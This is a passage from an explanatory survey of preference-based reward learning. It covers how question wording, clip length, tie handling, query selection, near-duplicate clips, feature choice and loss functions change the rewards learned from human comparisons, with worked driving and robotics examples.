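| Question only | 9 | Partial return | 55% | 65% |
| Question only | 9 | Regret | 70% | 69% |
| Question only, game with chance | 10 | Change in expected return | 68% | 69% |
| Question only, game with chance | 10 | Regret | 66% | 61% |

Displaying the score had the largest effects overall, which shows how readily people use a number on the screen. But displaying it requires knowing the reward, which people working on a real project are still trying to find out.

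Training worked within the same game. To test whether it carried over to another, the researchers trained people on the delivery game and then had them compare clips from a space game with different rewards. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not. The regret group reported more difficulty concentrating and less confidence in their calculations, so the researchers suspect fatigue. There was also less room for improvement, since the control group already agreed with the regret model 73% of the time. The researchers asked the trained groups a question that named the quantity they had learned, such as which path had the highest "score so far", but asked the control group which path it preferred, so some of the effect may come from the wording instead of the training.

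Asking about immediate outcomes moved answers towards partial return by about ten percentage points. Asking about decision-making had no clear effect, perhaps because people already judge that way without instruction. The researchers then added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random exit, so that regret and change in expected return would differ. With the tunnels in place, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to move answers towards change in expected return. By their more sensitive measure, the question moved answers significantly towards regret instead.

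The shifts in raters' answers usually carried through to the learned rewards. In the game without tunnels, when the program used the matching model, both reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the neutral question. The main exception was training raters in partial return, which made their answers fit the model better but still produced poor rewards. The researchers attributed the poor rewards partly to missing queries. When they added 50 simulated answers to pairs in which one clip reached the goal early, results improved for every group.

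These experiments are good evidence that wording can matter, but weaker evidence of how much it matters. The question experiment compared groups of nine people, and its statistical tests treated their several hundred answers as if each came from a different person. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 participants for failing attention and comprehension checks.

### Clip length

The three models agree if chance plays no part, both clips start in the same state and both run to the end of the drive. The choice of model therefore tends to matter less with longer clips. In simulations with clips of 1 to 20 steps, Knox and colleagues found that the partial return model did clearly better with longer clips when the simulated raters never erred, and somewhat better when they did. Clip length made little difference to the regret model. When raters never erred, the two models performed about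 equally well at 20 steps.

In the overtaking example, shortening the clips can reverse a rater's usual choice. Suppose the clips stop after four seconds, while both cars are still behind the truck and the one that will overtake is following too closely. Both have covered 100 metres. With a gap weight of −0.2 and ignoring jerk, the car that will overtake has a partial return of 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 and the other has 2. A rater who judges by partial return would choose the car that stays behind 69% of the time. Over the full 20 seconds, the same rater would choose overtaking 69% of the time. The program can allow for this if it is designed for raters who judge only the four seconds shown. But a rater who realizes that the tailgating car is about to pass may already prefer it, and the program would then infer that this person doesn't mind tailgating.

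The partial return of a single-step clip does not depend on the discount factor, so raters' answers about such clips can't show how much later rewards should count. Changing the discount factor often changes the best policy, and Knox and colleagues call the choice of its value arbitrary in this case.

Longer clips take raters more time to watch. *SP3O* (2026), which trains policies from comparisons of clips without fitting a reward, analyses the trade-off between clip length and the number of comparisons. If raters can watch $N$ seconds in total and each clip lasts $L$ seconds, they can compare $N/2L$ pairs. With 2,000 seconds, that means 500 pairs of two-second clips or 50 pairs of twenty-second ones. Raters have to guess what happens next when clips are short, but using longer clips leaves fewer answers to average over. The best length depends on how good the raters' guesses are.

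A long clip also makes it harder to tell which moment the rater liked or disliked. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories despite this, because partial return over short clips describes human answers poorly. The human experiments in *S-EPOA* (2024), by contrast, used 1.5-second clips.

In the Gran Turismo study, Muslimani and colleagues measured how well a reward agreed with a set of comparisons, using drives of 2,040 to 12,407 time steps. Calculating returns on 500-step segments gave about the same result as using full drives, which is some evidence that the calculation doesn't need a full drive. But the preferences all concerned full drives, and raters who see only 500 steps might answer differently.

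### Ties, instructions and reasons

Some raters will see no difference between two clips. Christiano and colleagues and Knox and colleagues both counted a tie as half a vote for each clip. Suppose that of 20 people judging the overtaking pair, four prefer overtaking, six prefer staying behind and ten call it a tie. Counting the ties as half votes gives 9 to 11 and a gap weight of about −0.45, with the other weights fixed. Dropping the ties gives 4 to 6 and a weight of −0.5. Half votes can't reverse the majority on a single pair, but they can change the fitted weights enough to reverse a decision in some other situation.

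Knox and colleagues also offered "can't tell" as an answer and left those responses out. This is easy to justify because a person who can't judge a pair has not called the clips equally good. It is less clear what happens when one button covers both "can't tell" and "equally good". *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) simulates raters who skip some queries, call similar clips equal, give too much weight to the end of a clip and make mistakes. The rewards learned from their answers differ substantially from those learned from perfect answers. Because the simulation applies these faults together, it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from ties.

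Designers can tell raters how to break ties. In the experiments in *S-EPOA*, the raters, who were the paper's authors, followed written rules for comparing simulated robots. They judged a walking robot first on whether it was upright and then on its speed. If two running cheetahs had similar speeds, they preferred the one that had travelled further, and if two four-legged robots moved equally fast, they preferred the one with its body higher off the ground. These rules are already a reward written in words, so an attentive rater adds little to them, and the reward learned from such answers depends on whatever reasons the designers had for ranking uprightness above speed.

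If raters gave ratings instead of comparisons, a cyclist could say that a close pass was terrifying, not just worse than the alternative. But the designer would have to decide whether one person's 2 out of 10 means the same as another's, and a rater's scale might drift. Ali and colleagues' result on five-point scales suggests that the answer format can change what a chatbot learns, but it doesn't show which format is right for a car.

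Raters can also give reasons. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people choose the better of two clips and label their reasons, and the reward model learns to predict the labels as well as the choice. The labels could help in the overtaking example, where ten answers about one pair determined only a combination of the three weights. If most of those who preferred staying behind chose "too close" and few chose "jerky", the gap weight probably accounts for most of that preference. But if raters pick from a fixed list, someone has to write it, and a rater who was annoyed that the car didn't signal can't report that unless the list includes it.

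### Choosing the next query

A program that chooses which questions to put to raters needs a measure of how useful each answer would be. The usual measure is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward's weights. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out that information gain treats all weights as equally worth knowing, including those that affect only a few trajectories. They let the designer choose a measure of how similar two rewards are in practice, such as whether they predict the same answers or rank trajectories the same way. The program then selects the question expected to make the remaining candidate rewards most similar on that measure.

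They tested this by learning a reward in one setting and using it in another. In the simplest test, trajectories had 15 features, 10 of which were distributed differently in the new setting. Both new methods beat information gain, and each did best on the measure it was designed for. They beat it again in a simulated feeding task, where the program learned the reward with one robot arm and used it with another. In a test on online comments, however, the method designed to predict answers also did best on the measure designed for rankings.

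The designer's definition of a good reward affects which questions raters get. The designer can sensibly choose a definition based on what the reward will be used for, but that can still leave hard choices. For example, if the measure averages over ordinary traffic, the program will ask few questions about near misses with cyclists, because they make up little of the average.

All the answers in these tests came from simulated raters who followed the Bradley-Terry model and agreed with the true reward about 95% of the time. The program used the same model to predict which questions would be informative. In the comparison of active methods on control tasks, selecting queries did no better than picking them at random when the raters were real crowd workers. Active selection may be less useful when people don't answer as the model predicts.

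### Matching the question to the model

Someone who thinks feedback removes arbitrary choices can reply that designers have a reason to choose one question over another. They should ask about immediate outcomes if the program treats answers as based on partial return, and about decisions if it treats them as based on regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' results support this reply, since matching the question to the program's interpretation improved the learned rewards in most of their tests.

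Matching the question to the interpretation of its answers rules out bad combinations but leaves more than one good one. Whether the choice among them matters depends on what raters have in mind when they answer. If each rater has one underlying reward, as in the delivery game, questions about outcomes and questions about decisions both measure it. With enough answers and the right queries, both should lead to the same driving, and the choice between them would be a matter of convenience, like the choice between feet and metres.

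Passengers on a real road have not been taught a reward. A passenger asked which clip shows better decision-making may think like a driving examiner and favour long gaps and early braking. The same passenger, asked which clip had better immediate outcomes, may think about comfort and arriving on time. The two questions would then measure different things, and no preference model could convert one into the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to change how people report their reward without changing the reward. Their experiments couldn't test whether a question changes what people value, because the researchers had fixed the values in advance. To test this, researchers could randomly assign passengers to one of the two questions, show both groups the same clips, fit each group's answers with the matching preference model, and compare how the resulting cars drive.

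Where regret is feasible, two reasons to favour it are that it predicts answers to neutral questions better and that people seem to find it more natural. After training, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. The lower rating is a problem for anyone who wants to train raters in partial return because it is easier to compute. Having raters apply a rule they only half agree with may be acceptable if their role is to provide evidence, but it is much harder to justify if they are deciding on the public's behalf how cars should behave.

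Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote three candidate questions for each model and chose the exact wording by a ranked vote among themselves. One of the losing candidates asked which path an expert would be more likely to take. A vote is a reasonable way to pick a question to test, but the result in the game with tunnels shows that researchers can guess wrongly about how a question will affect people's answers. A pilot study with a few dozen people could compare the candidates, so a designer who skips it can't say that no reasons were available for choosing one over another. Designers may also not need to choose a single question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting judgements of both outcomes and decisions, since the first show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and the second show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

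## Which behaviours are compared with which

A rater can only choose between the clips on the screen. A designer or a program selects which trajectories to compare, and a different selection can produce a different reward even if every rater answers honestly and nobody's tastes change.

### Adding a clip that nobody ranks first

Suppose the comparison set contains two clips of a car that has caught up with a truck. The car overtakes in clip A and stays behind in clip B. Suppose also that 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B. The designer then adds a third clip, B′, in which the car stays behind but brakes a little roughly. The raters who prefer A rank the clips A, B, B′, and those who prefer B rank them B, B′, A.

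| Clip | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against B′ | Average without B′ | Average with B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: overtake | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B: stay behind | 40% | – | 100% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| B′: stay behind, rough braking | 40% | 0% | – | – | 0.2 |

When all pairs are equally common, as in the example of the three driving styles, a Bradley-Terry fit to pooled answers ranks clips by average win rate. Overtaking (A) ranks first until B′ is added, and then staying behind (B) does, although nobody has changed their mind. The fitted return for A goes from 0.41 higher than for B to about 0.3 lower. The model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer staying behind to overtaking, although 60% of the raters preferred overtaking.

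This happens because the model gives each clip only one number. Everyone prefers B to B′, and the model can fit that preference only by raising B's return or lowering that of B′, which also changes how both compare with A. If the designer also adds a rough version of overtaking, A comes first again, by 0.73 to 0.60. The winner depends on how many inferior versions of each manoeuvre the set happens to contain.

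The example works only if the raters disagree. If they all had the same reward and answered as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, one set of returns would fit every pair, and adding B′ would not change the ranking, given enough answers. A reward learned from one person is therefore less exposed to the problem than one pooled across raters. The raters must also notice the rough braking reliably, because B comes first only if more than 80% of answers favour it over B′. A jolt that everyone can see would be enough.

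### Robustness to near-duplicates

Voting theorists call options like B and B′ clones. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) defines two candidates as perfect clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Under a few voting rules, such as instant-runoff voting, removing one of two perfect clones can only change the winner from that clone to the other. The Borda count lacks this property. Delemazure shows that with four or more candidates, the property can fail for approximate clones under all three well-known rules that have it for perfect clones. But in data from Scottish local elections, small deliberating groups and figure-skating judges, the closer a pair was to being perfect clones, the less often removing one of them changed the winner.

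Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt the idea to learned rewards. They place each option at a point in a space of features, so that similar options lie close together. Let $\hat r$ be the reward learned from a set of options $M$, and let $\hat r'$ be the reward learned after adding a new option $x'$ within a distance $\epsilon$ of some $x$ in $M$. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance $\delta>0$, there is an $\epsilon>0$ small enough to guarantee that

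$$|\hat r'(x)-\hat r'(x')|\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad|\hat r(y)-\hat r'(y)|\le\delta\ \text{ for every } y \text{ in } M.$$

The two near-duplicates must get nearly the same reward, and the rewards of all the existing options must barely change. The definition applies only when the answers match the population's true preferences, so random error in a small sample doesn't count against a method.

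Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit fails this test, even when the new option is an exact copy of an existing one. In their counterexample, option $a$ beats $b$ in 64% of answers, $b$ beats $c$ in 64%, and $c$ beats $a$ in 55%. Option $a$ has the highest average win rate, at 0.54, compared with 0.50 for $b$. Adding a copy of $c$ gives $a$ a second opponent it usually loses to and $b$ a second opponent it usually beats. The averages become 0.51 for $a$ and 0.55 for $b$, so $b$ comes first.

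Designers can merge exact copies before fitting. For near-duplicates, Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each option by the share of the whole space that lies closer to it than to any other option. The fitting program then counts each comparison in proportion to the product of the two options' weights. They prove that this method is robust to near-duplicates. In their example, options at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-duplicate of the third option is added, the first two weights become 0.34 and 0.24, and the third option shares the remaining 0.42 with its near-duplicate.

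The proof assumes that every rater's reward changes smoothly with distance, that the designer knows the space of options and how to measure distance in it, and that there are enough answers about every pair. The truck example breaks the first assumption. Raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model would split almost evenly between two clips that differ only slightly, but these raters all choose B. If A has half the weight and the other two clips have a quarter each, B still comes first, with a weighted average win rate of 0.575 to A's 0.55. Replacing each split vote with the majority's choice, as many developers of language models do, would put A first.

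To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of rater who valued food, art and romance differently. With the standard fit, adding near-duplicates changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weighted fit, the rewards hardly changed. The researchers point out that the test doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause problems in practice.

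For driving, the hardest assumption to satisfy may be the one about distance. Suppose two overtaking cars follow almost the same path for twenty seconds, but one leaves a cyclist 1.5 metres of room and the other leaves 80 centimetres. They are near-duplicates if the designer measures the average distance between their paths, but not if the measure is how close each car comes to the cyclist. Halpern and colleagues point out that the weighted method saves designers from hunting for duplicates but requires them to specify which options count as close. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) uses a different scheme, which draws a ball around each option, with a fixed radius that the designer has to choose, and makes options share the regions where their balls overlap.

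### Guessing what else a person could have done

When a program learns from comparisons, it has a record of which two clips the rater saw. When it learns from demonstrations, it needs an assumption about what else the person could have done. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study what happens when that assumption is wrong. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger one. If a robot is programmed to assume the shopper saw both, it will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

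The researchers simulated people who showed a robot how to cross a grid with patches of lava. Each person picked the best available path, and the robot inferred a reward from that choice using its own list of possible paths. The researchers then measured how much return the robot lost compared with a robot that had the right list. A negative loss means the robot did better with the wrong list.

| Robot's list compared with the person's | Best path available to the person? | Average return lost |
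|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Includes extra options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Includes extra options | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

Freedman and colleagues prove why the first two results cancel exactly. If the person would choose the same path from either list, swapping the lists reverses the sign of the loss, so the average loss is zero when both orders are equally likely.

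The last kind of mismatch does the most harm because the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. For example, a driver might mount the kerb because the only alternative is hitting the car in front. If the robot's list consists of mounting the kerb, stopping in time and moving into a free lane, it will infer that the driver likes mounting kerbs. Adding the collision to the list gives the robot at least one worse option to compare with the kerb. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a long list.

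The average of 2.06 comes from only 24 cases, and a single case accounts for about half of it. The median loss was zero in every category, so a wrong list often didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The researchers drew most of the lists at random. When they simulated people who considered only paths that ended at the goal, the robot lost 0.67, even though its list contained only one extra path.

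Comparisons avoid this mistake as long as the program keeps both clips. A rater who prefers mounting the kerb to a collision has judged only that it is better than colliding, which doesn't imply that they approve of mounting kerbs in general. But if an engineer kept only the preferred clips and used them as demonstrations, the program would again have to guess what the alternatives were.

### Many versions of the same option

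The number of similar options also matters in the usual model of demonstrations, which gives a trajectory with return $R$ a probability proportional to $e^{R}$. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right and both paths are equally good, the model gives each a probability of one half. If there are two more paths on the right, almost identical to the existing right-hand path, the probability of going left drops to a quarter.

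Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, argue that this is a poor description of people. It is also a common situation, because trajectories vary continuously and some manoeuvres have many more close variants than others. Their model, LESS, divides each trajectory's score by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

$$P(\xi)\propto\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\bar\xi}s(\xi,\bar\xi)},$$

where $s(\xi,\bar\xi)$ measures how similar two trajectories are in their features. The three paths on the right then share the probability that the single path had before, and the probability of going left stays at one half.

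An online experiment tested the prediction. In a group that saw one good path on each side, 47.5% of those who chose a good path went left. A second group of 37 people saw three good paths on the right, and 41% of them chose left. For this group, the usual model predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. With only 37 people, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 26% to 57%. That range is enough to reject the usual model's prediction but not to confirm that people ignore duplicates entirely.

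Bobu and colleagues also showed that the choice of alternatives affects what a program learns from a demonstration. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a mug, for example to keep it away from a laptop. A program can't list every path the arm could have taken, so it compares the demonstration with a random sample of paths. The researchers drew ten samples of each size and checked how much the inferred preferences varied between them. On the laptop task, the preferences varied more under the usual model than under LESS with samples of 10 to 100 paths, but the difference was not significant with 300 or 1,000. When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, LESS gave less consistent results than the usual model, but the variation under both models shrank towards zero as the samples grew. A designer with enough computing power can therefore make an inference depend less on which random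 sample the program drew by using a larger one.

### How programs generate the trajectories

Most comparison sets come from the controller being trained, which may begin by acting at random. Christiano and colleagues had their program consider ten times as many pairs as it showed to raters and keep those on which three separately fitted reward networks disagreed most. In some tasks, this selection worked worse than picking pairs at random. They also reduced the rate of queries during training, roughly halving it each time the number of steps doubled. Raters therefore answered about as many queries between the first and second million steps as over the next two million, so early, clumsy behaviour made up a large share of the data.

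Bewley and colleagues compared each new flight of their simulated jet with randomly chosen earlier ones, making 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights, or about 5% of all possible pairs. One setting in their planning software controls how quickly it settles on a single plan. If it settles quickly, the jet mostly repeats what the current reward favours, so the judge sees less varied flying. They call the right balance between repetition and variety "especially crucial" when learning a reward, but no one could tell from the finished reward which setting they used.

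Random actions produce variety but seldom coordinated behaviour. In the racing game Enduro, for example, a controller that explores at random rarely passes another car. Christiano and colleagues' human raters helped by favouring clips that showed any progress towards passing, and the controller trained on their preferences did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the game's own score.

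Designers can also vary the reward and collect the resulting trajectories. For their grid experiments, Freedman and colleagues gathered every path that was best under at least one candidate set of weights, so the collection covers whatever the candidate rewards could lead a controller to do. But if no candidate reward has a term for signalling, raters may never see a clip in which the car signals before it pulls out.

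Raters can't judge behaviour that never appears in the clips. Suppose the current policy overtakes only 2% of the trucks it meets, and the program draws 700 pairs of clips at random from these encounters. About 27 pairs will show one car overtaking and one staying behind, and probably none will show two cars overtaking. Raters may have firm views on how much room a car should leave when it pulls out, but the data will contain almost nothing about them. If the overtaking in those few clips is clumsy, raters will reject it, the next policy will overtake even less, and raters may never see it done well. Such gaps can also cause trouble later if someone uses the finished reward to train a new controller that behaves differently.

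### Matching the set to the road

One reply is that the comparison set need not be arbitrary, because it should reflect the situations the controller will face. A city bus company has good reason to leave out motorways, and traffic recordings can show how often its buses meet cyclists, roadworks or double-parked vans.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, give this reply some theoretical support. They study a common way of building comparisons for language models, in which a program draws $N$ candidate answers and pairs the best one with another. In the simplest version, the rejected answer is a separate random draw from the same source. With unlimited data, the fitted reward of an option $y$ is then

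$$r(y)=\log\frac{P_{\text{best}}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)}+\text{constant},$$

where $P_{\text{base}}(y)$ is how often the source produces $y$ and $P_{\text{best}}(y)$ is how often $y$ is the best of the $N$ candidates. This follows from a more general result in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). The fitted reward always ranks the options correctly, but the distances between them depend on $N$ and on the mix of candidates.

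Those distances matter when a controller has to weigh risks. Suppose everyone ranks a clean pass above waiting behind the truck, and waiting above a near miss. Pulling out on a blind bend is equally likely to lead to a clean pass or a near miss. The table applies the formula with $N=2$ to two invented mixes of candidates.

| Share of clean passes, waits and near misses | Reward for a clean pass | Reward for waiting | Reward for a near miss | Average for pulling out | What the car does |
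|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.51 | 0 | −1.10 | −0.29 | Waits |
| 85%, 5% and 10% | 0.14 | −1.39 | −2.30 | −1.08 | Pulls out |

The raters agree completely and never make a mistake, yet the mix of clips determines whether the car pulls out on a blind bend. This would not happen if the raters compared each pair directly, with the kind of noise the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

Pukdee and colleagues advise designers to generate more candidates that fall between the options whose comparison matters most in use, because this widens the gap between those options' fitted rewards. They recommend a larger $N$ when raters' answers are the scarce resource, and a smaller $N$ when generated candidates are. This advice gives designers a reason for their choice of candidates, but they still have to decide which comparisons matter most and whether the wider gap exaggerates how much people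 care about the difference.

Traffic records can show how often a car will come up behind a truck, but not how many clips should show it staying behind and how many should show it overtaking. The result in the truck example depended on those numbers. The records do show what human drivers did, but a new controller may have other options, and how often people choose a manoeuvre is a poor guide to how many versions of it raters should see. The situations a car meets also depend on how it drives. A car that never overtakes will never have to merge back in front of a truck, so a set of clips based on its own experience will leave merging out.

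A designer can check how much this matters without asking raters anything new. For example, they can group the clips by manoeuvre, drop most of the near-duplicates from the largest groups, fit the reward again, and compare how cars trained on the old and new rewards drive. If the cars drive the same way, the number of near-duplicates was not an arbitrary choice in the sense used here. If they don't, the original answers may still show which way of driving to choose, since 60% of the raters who compared overtaking directly with staying behind chose to overtake.

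## Features, model class and training loss

After the raters answer, the designer still has to choose which measurements the reward can use, what kind of model to fit and how to score the fit. Two designers with the same clips and answers can choose differently and end up with controllers that behave differently.

### Choosing the features

Bewley and colleagues wanted their 30 features for the fast jet to be detailed enough for all three flying tasks without giving the learning program too many hints. The features include distance, closing speed, altitude, g-force and thrust. They also include the size of the roll angle and of the sideways offset, but not their direction, so no feature distinguishes left from right. If a pilot preferred to turn left, perhaps for a better view, the learned reward would still treat both turns alike, however many queries the pilot answered.

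Driving studies have often used shorter lists of features. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* started with four hand-coded features for lane keeping, speed, heading and collision avoidance. It then added a fifth, the output of a small neural network fitted to each driver's answers. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 queries for fitting and 75 for testing. For 14 of them, the extra feature improved predictions of the test answers by 2% to 21%. It didn't help for the remaining driver, whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted better than any other driver's. The best trajectory under that driver's new reward was unsafe.

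The best trajectories were almost identical for nearly all the drivers with only the hand-coded features, but varied when the fifth feature was added. Some of the agreement between drivers in earlier studies may therefore reflect features too coarse to express their differences. But the network had about 600 parameters and was fitted to only 70 answers (the other 30 were used to choose between training runs), so some of the new variety may be noise. Fitting the network separately to two halves of one driver's answers would show how much.

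The researchers also had to choose the network's inputs. They gave it the car's lateral position, heading and speed, and its straight-line distance from the other car. That distance is the same whether the other car is ten metres ahead or behind, so the network had to score both positions equally. When the researchers added an input showing whether the gap along the road was growing or shrinking, one driver's feature showed a preference for being in front, but the input did not have this effect for every driver.

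### Weighted sums, trees and networks

In a weighted sum, each extra unit of a feature changes the reward by the same amount. Such a reward can favour being nearer to another jet or further away, but it can't favour an ideal distance of 20 unless the designer adds a feature for how far the distance is from 20. A decision tree uses yes-or-no tests on the features to sort moments into groups, called leaves, and gives every moment in a leaf the same reward. A neural network can approximate almost any pattern, but nobody can tell what the pattern is by reading the network's thousands of numbers.

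Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, proposed trees because people need to understand a reward to judge whether it matches what raters want. In the later version for the jet, the program first uses the Bradley-Terry model to estimate a return $g_i$ for each trajectory. It spreads this return evenly over the trajectory's $T_i$ steps and gives each leaf $l$ the average of the steps that fall in it:

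$$r_l=\frac{\sum_i n_{il}\,g_i/T_i}{\sum_i n_{il}},$$

where $n_{il}$ is the number of steps that trajectory $i$ spends in the leaf. Suppose two 20-step flights have estimated returns of 10 and −10, so their steps are worth 0.5 and −0.5. A leaf with four steps from the good flight and one from the bad flight gets (4 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.3. The program grows the tree one question at a time, then removes questions that contribute little.

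Spreading the return evenly gives the worst moment of a good flight as much credit as its best. In one finished tree, a leaf contained a single step from a good flight, at a moment when the jet was far from its target, so the leaf's reward was too high. Bewley and colleagues found the error by reading the tree and tracing the leaf back to the flight. They kept the even split because it was more robust than several complicated alternatives.

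### The aircraft experiment

Bewley and colleagues compared trees with neural networks on the follow, chase and landing tasks. No pilot took part. Their hand-written formulas supplied 1,000 preferences among 200 flights in each run, always choosing the flight with the higher return, and the researchers repeated each run ten times. They then measured how much flying quality the learned reward cost:

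$$\text{regret ratio}=\frac{G_{\text{formula}}-G_{\text{learned}}}{G_{\text{formula}}-G_{\text{random}}}.$$

The three returns are the formula's scores for a controller that uses the formula itself, one that uses the learned reward, and one that acts at random. A ratio of 0 means the learned reward worked as well as the formula, and 1 means it worked no better than random actions. The table gives the medians.

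| Task | Neural network | Tree grown to predict answers | Tree grown to reduce variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The negative ratio means that controllers using the learned reward scored better on the formula than controllers using the formula itself. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may give more helpful guidance along the way.

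Trees did worst on the follow task, which has the simplest formula, a weighted sum of three features. This is probably because a tree has to approximate a smooth slope with steps. A linear reward model could have matched the formula exactly, but the experiment didn't include one. With real pilots, nobody would know in advance whether a linear model was enough.

The best tree for the chase task had 17 leaves. It learned the penalty for flying below an altitude of 50, and the jet went below that limit in only 8 of 500 flights. The tree did not learn the ideal distance of 20, because the shortest distance in any of its questions was 43.3. The jet still flew slightly better than one using the formula. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) likewise found that policies trained on tree rewards often did about as well as those trained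 on network rewards.

When Bewley and colleagues added errors to the formulas' answers, both kinds of reward held up well until about 20% of the answers were wrong. Real pilots may still be harder to learn from than formulas that use the designers' own features.

### What counts as a good fit

The two kinds of tree in the table use the same features but differ in how the program chooses its next question. One rule picks the question that leaves the fewest wrongly predicted answers. The other picks the question that makes the estimated returns within each leaf most alike, which is faster to compute. Switching from the second rule to the first cut the median regret ratio on the follow task from 0.284 to 0.120. This comparison gave the designers a good reason to prefer the first rule, so the choice was no longer arbitrary.

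But better predictions don't guarantee better flying. On the follow and landing tasks, the trees predicted the formulas' answers more accurately than the networks did but gave no lower regret. A designer would choose trees for these tasks if judging by predictions, but networks if judging by flying. With real pilots, only the predictions would be easy to compare, because there would be no formula to score the flying.

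Counting wrong predictions also ignores how strongly people prefer one clip. In the overtaking example, six raters in ten preferred staying behind. Any gap weight below −0.4 predicts that majority and gets the other four answers wrong, so −0.41 and −50 score the same. Maximum likelihood, which also uses the size of the majority, picks about −0.5. The choice of loss can matter in practice too. In the Gran Turismo study, one weight was 0.5 under one loss and 7.0 under another.

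Minor settings can determine whether a learned reward reflects a rare concern. To keep trees small, Bewley and colleagues added a penalty of 0.005 per leaf to the share of answers a tree gets wrong. With 1,000 answers, a question must correct about five of them to stay in the tree. If a driving reward used the same setting, the tree would lose a rule about near misses with cyclists that corrected only three answers. Bewley and colleagues found their settings by informal search and took the lack of tuning as a sign that the exact values matter little. That may be true of average performance, but rare events have little effect on an average.

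### Good predictions for the wrong reason

A reward can predict raters' answers from something that merely accompanies what they care about, which researchers call causal confusion. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. In nearly all the training clips the spoon approaches from the front, so when raters prefer a spoon closer to the mouth, they also prefer one further back. If the spoon's front-to-back position is measured in centimetres, with 0 at the mouth and negative values towards the back of the head, a reward equal to minus the distance from the mouth gives −10 to a spoon ten centimetres in front, 0 at the mouth and −10 ten centimetres behind it. A reward equal to minus the position gives −10, 0 and +10. The two rewards agree on every clip in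 which the spoon stays in front, but a robot maximizing the second would move the spoon behind the patient's head.

Tien and colleagues fitted neural networks to about 52,000 simulated comparisons for each of three tasks. The networks accurately predicted new comparisons from the same source, but the robots trained with these networks often failed.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
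|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored these failing robots above the successful ones, so the training algorithm did not cause the failures. The reaching arm, for instance, folded up and spun. Fast movement had occurred slightly more often with high reward in the training clips, and the spinning arm moved far faster than anything in them.

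Leaving out irrelevant features helped the reaching arm a lot. It didn't help the feeding robot, because the feature that robot misused, the spoon's position, was relevant. Leaving out too much also caused failures. When the learned reward had no information about the food, the feeding robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%, because it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. Yet a robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. So a designer can't assume that the information a controller needs is also enough for the reward.

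Larger networks did not reliably perform better. For the scratching task, adding a hand-coded feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch greatly improved results, even though the network's inputs already included the measurements needed to compute this.

These experiments collected all their comparisons before training. If raters had also compared behavior during training, as they did for Christiano and colleagues, they would soon have seen a spoon behind the patient's head and rejected it. Tien and colleagues name querying raters repeatedly as a possible remedy.

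### Adding reasons to answers

Asking raters for reasons could help to separate the weights in the overtaking example, and it can also reduce causal confusion. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) simulated a robot that should pick up the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red during training. A standard Bradley-Terry fit predicted 98% of new answers of the same kind, but only 54% when the researchers swapped the colours.

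Their method represents each trajectory as a list of numbers, $\phi(\tau)$, and uses a language model to turn a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a direction in the same space. It then splits the trajectory's numbers into a part along that direction and a remainder:

$$\phi(\tau)=\phi_{\parallel}(\tau)+\phi_{\perp}(\tau).$$

The program must fit the rater's choice using the part of each clip that lies along the rater's reason. In the strict version of the method, it also pushes the rewards for the rest of each clip towards equality, so that colour can't account for the preference. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy on the swapped colours was 78%, compared with 54% for the standard fit. Some of the gain came from training at the same time on a second task, in which the larger cube was blue. Adding the second task alone raised accuracy to 60%.

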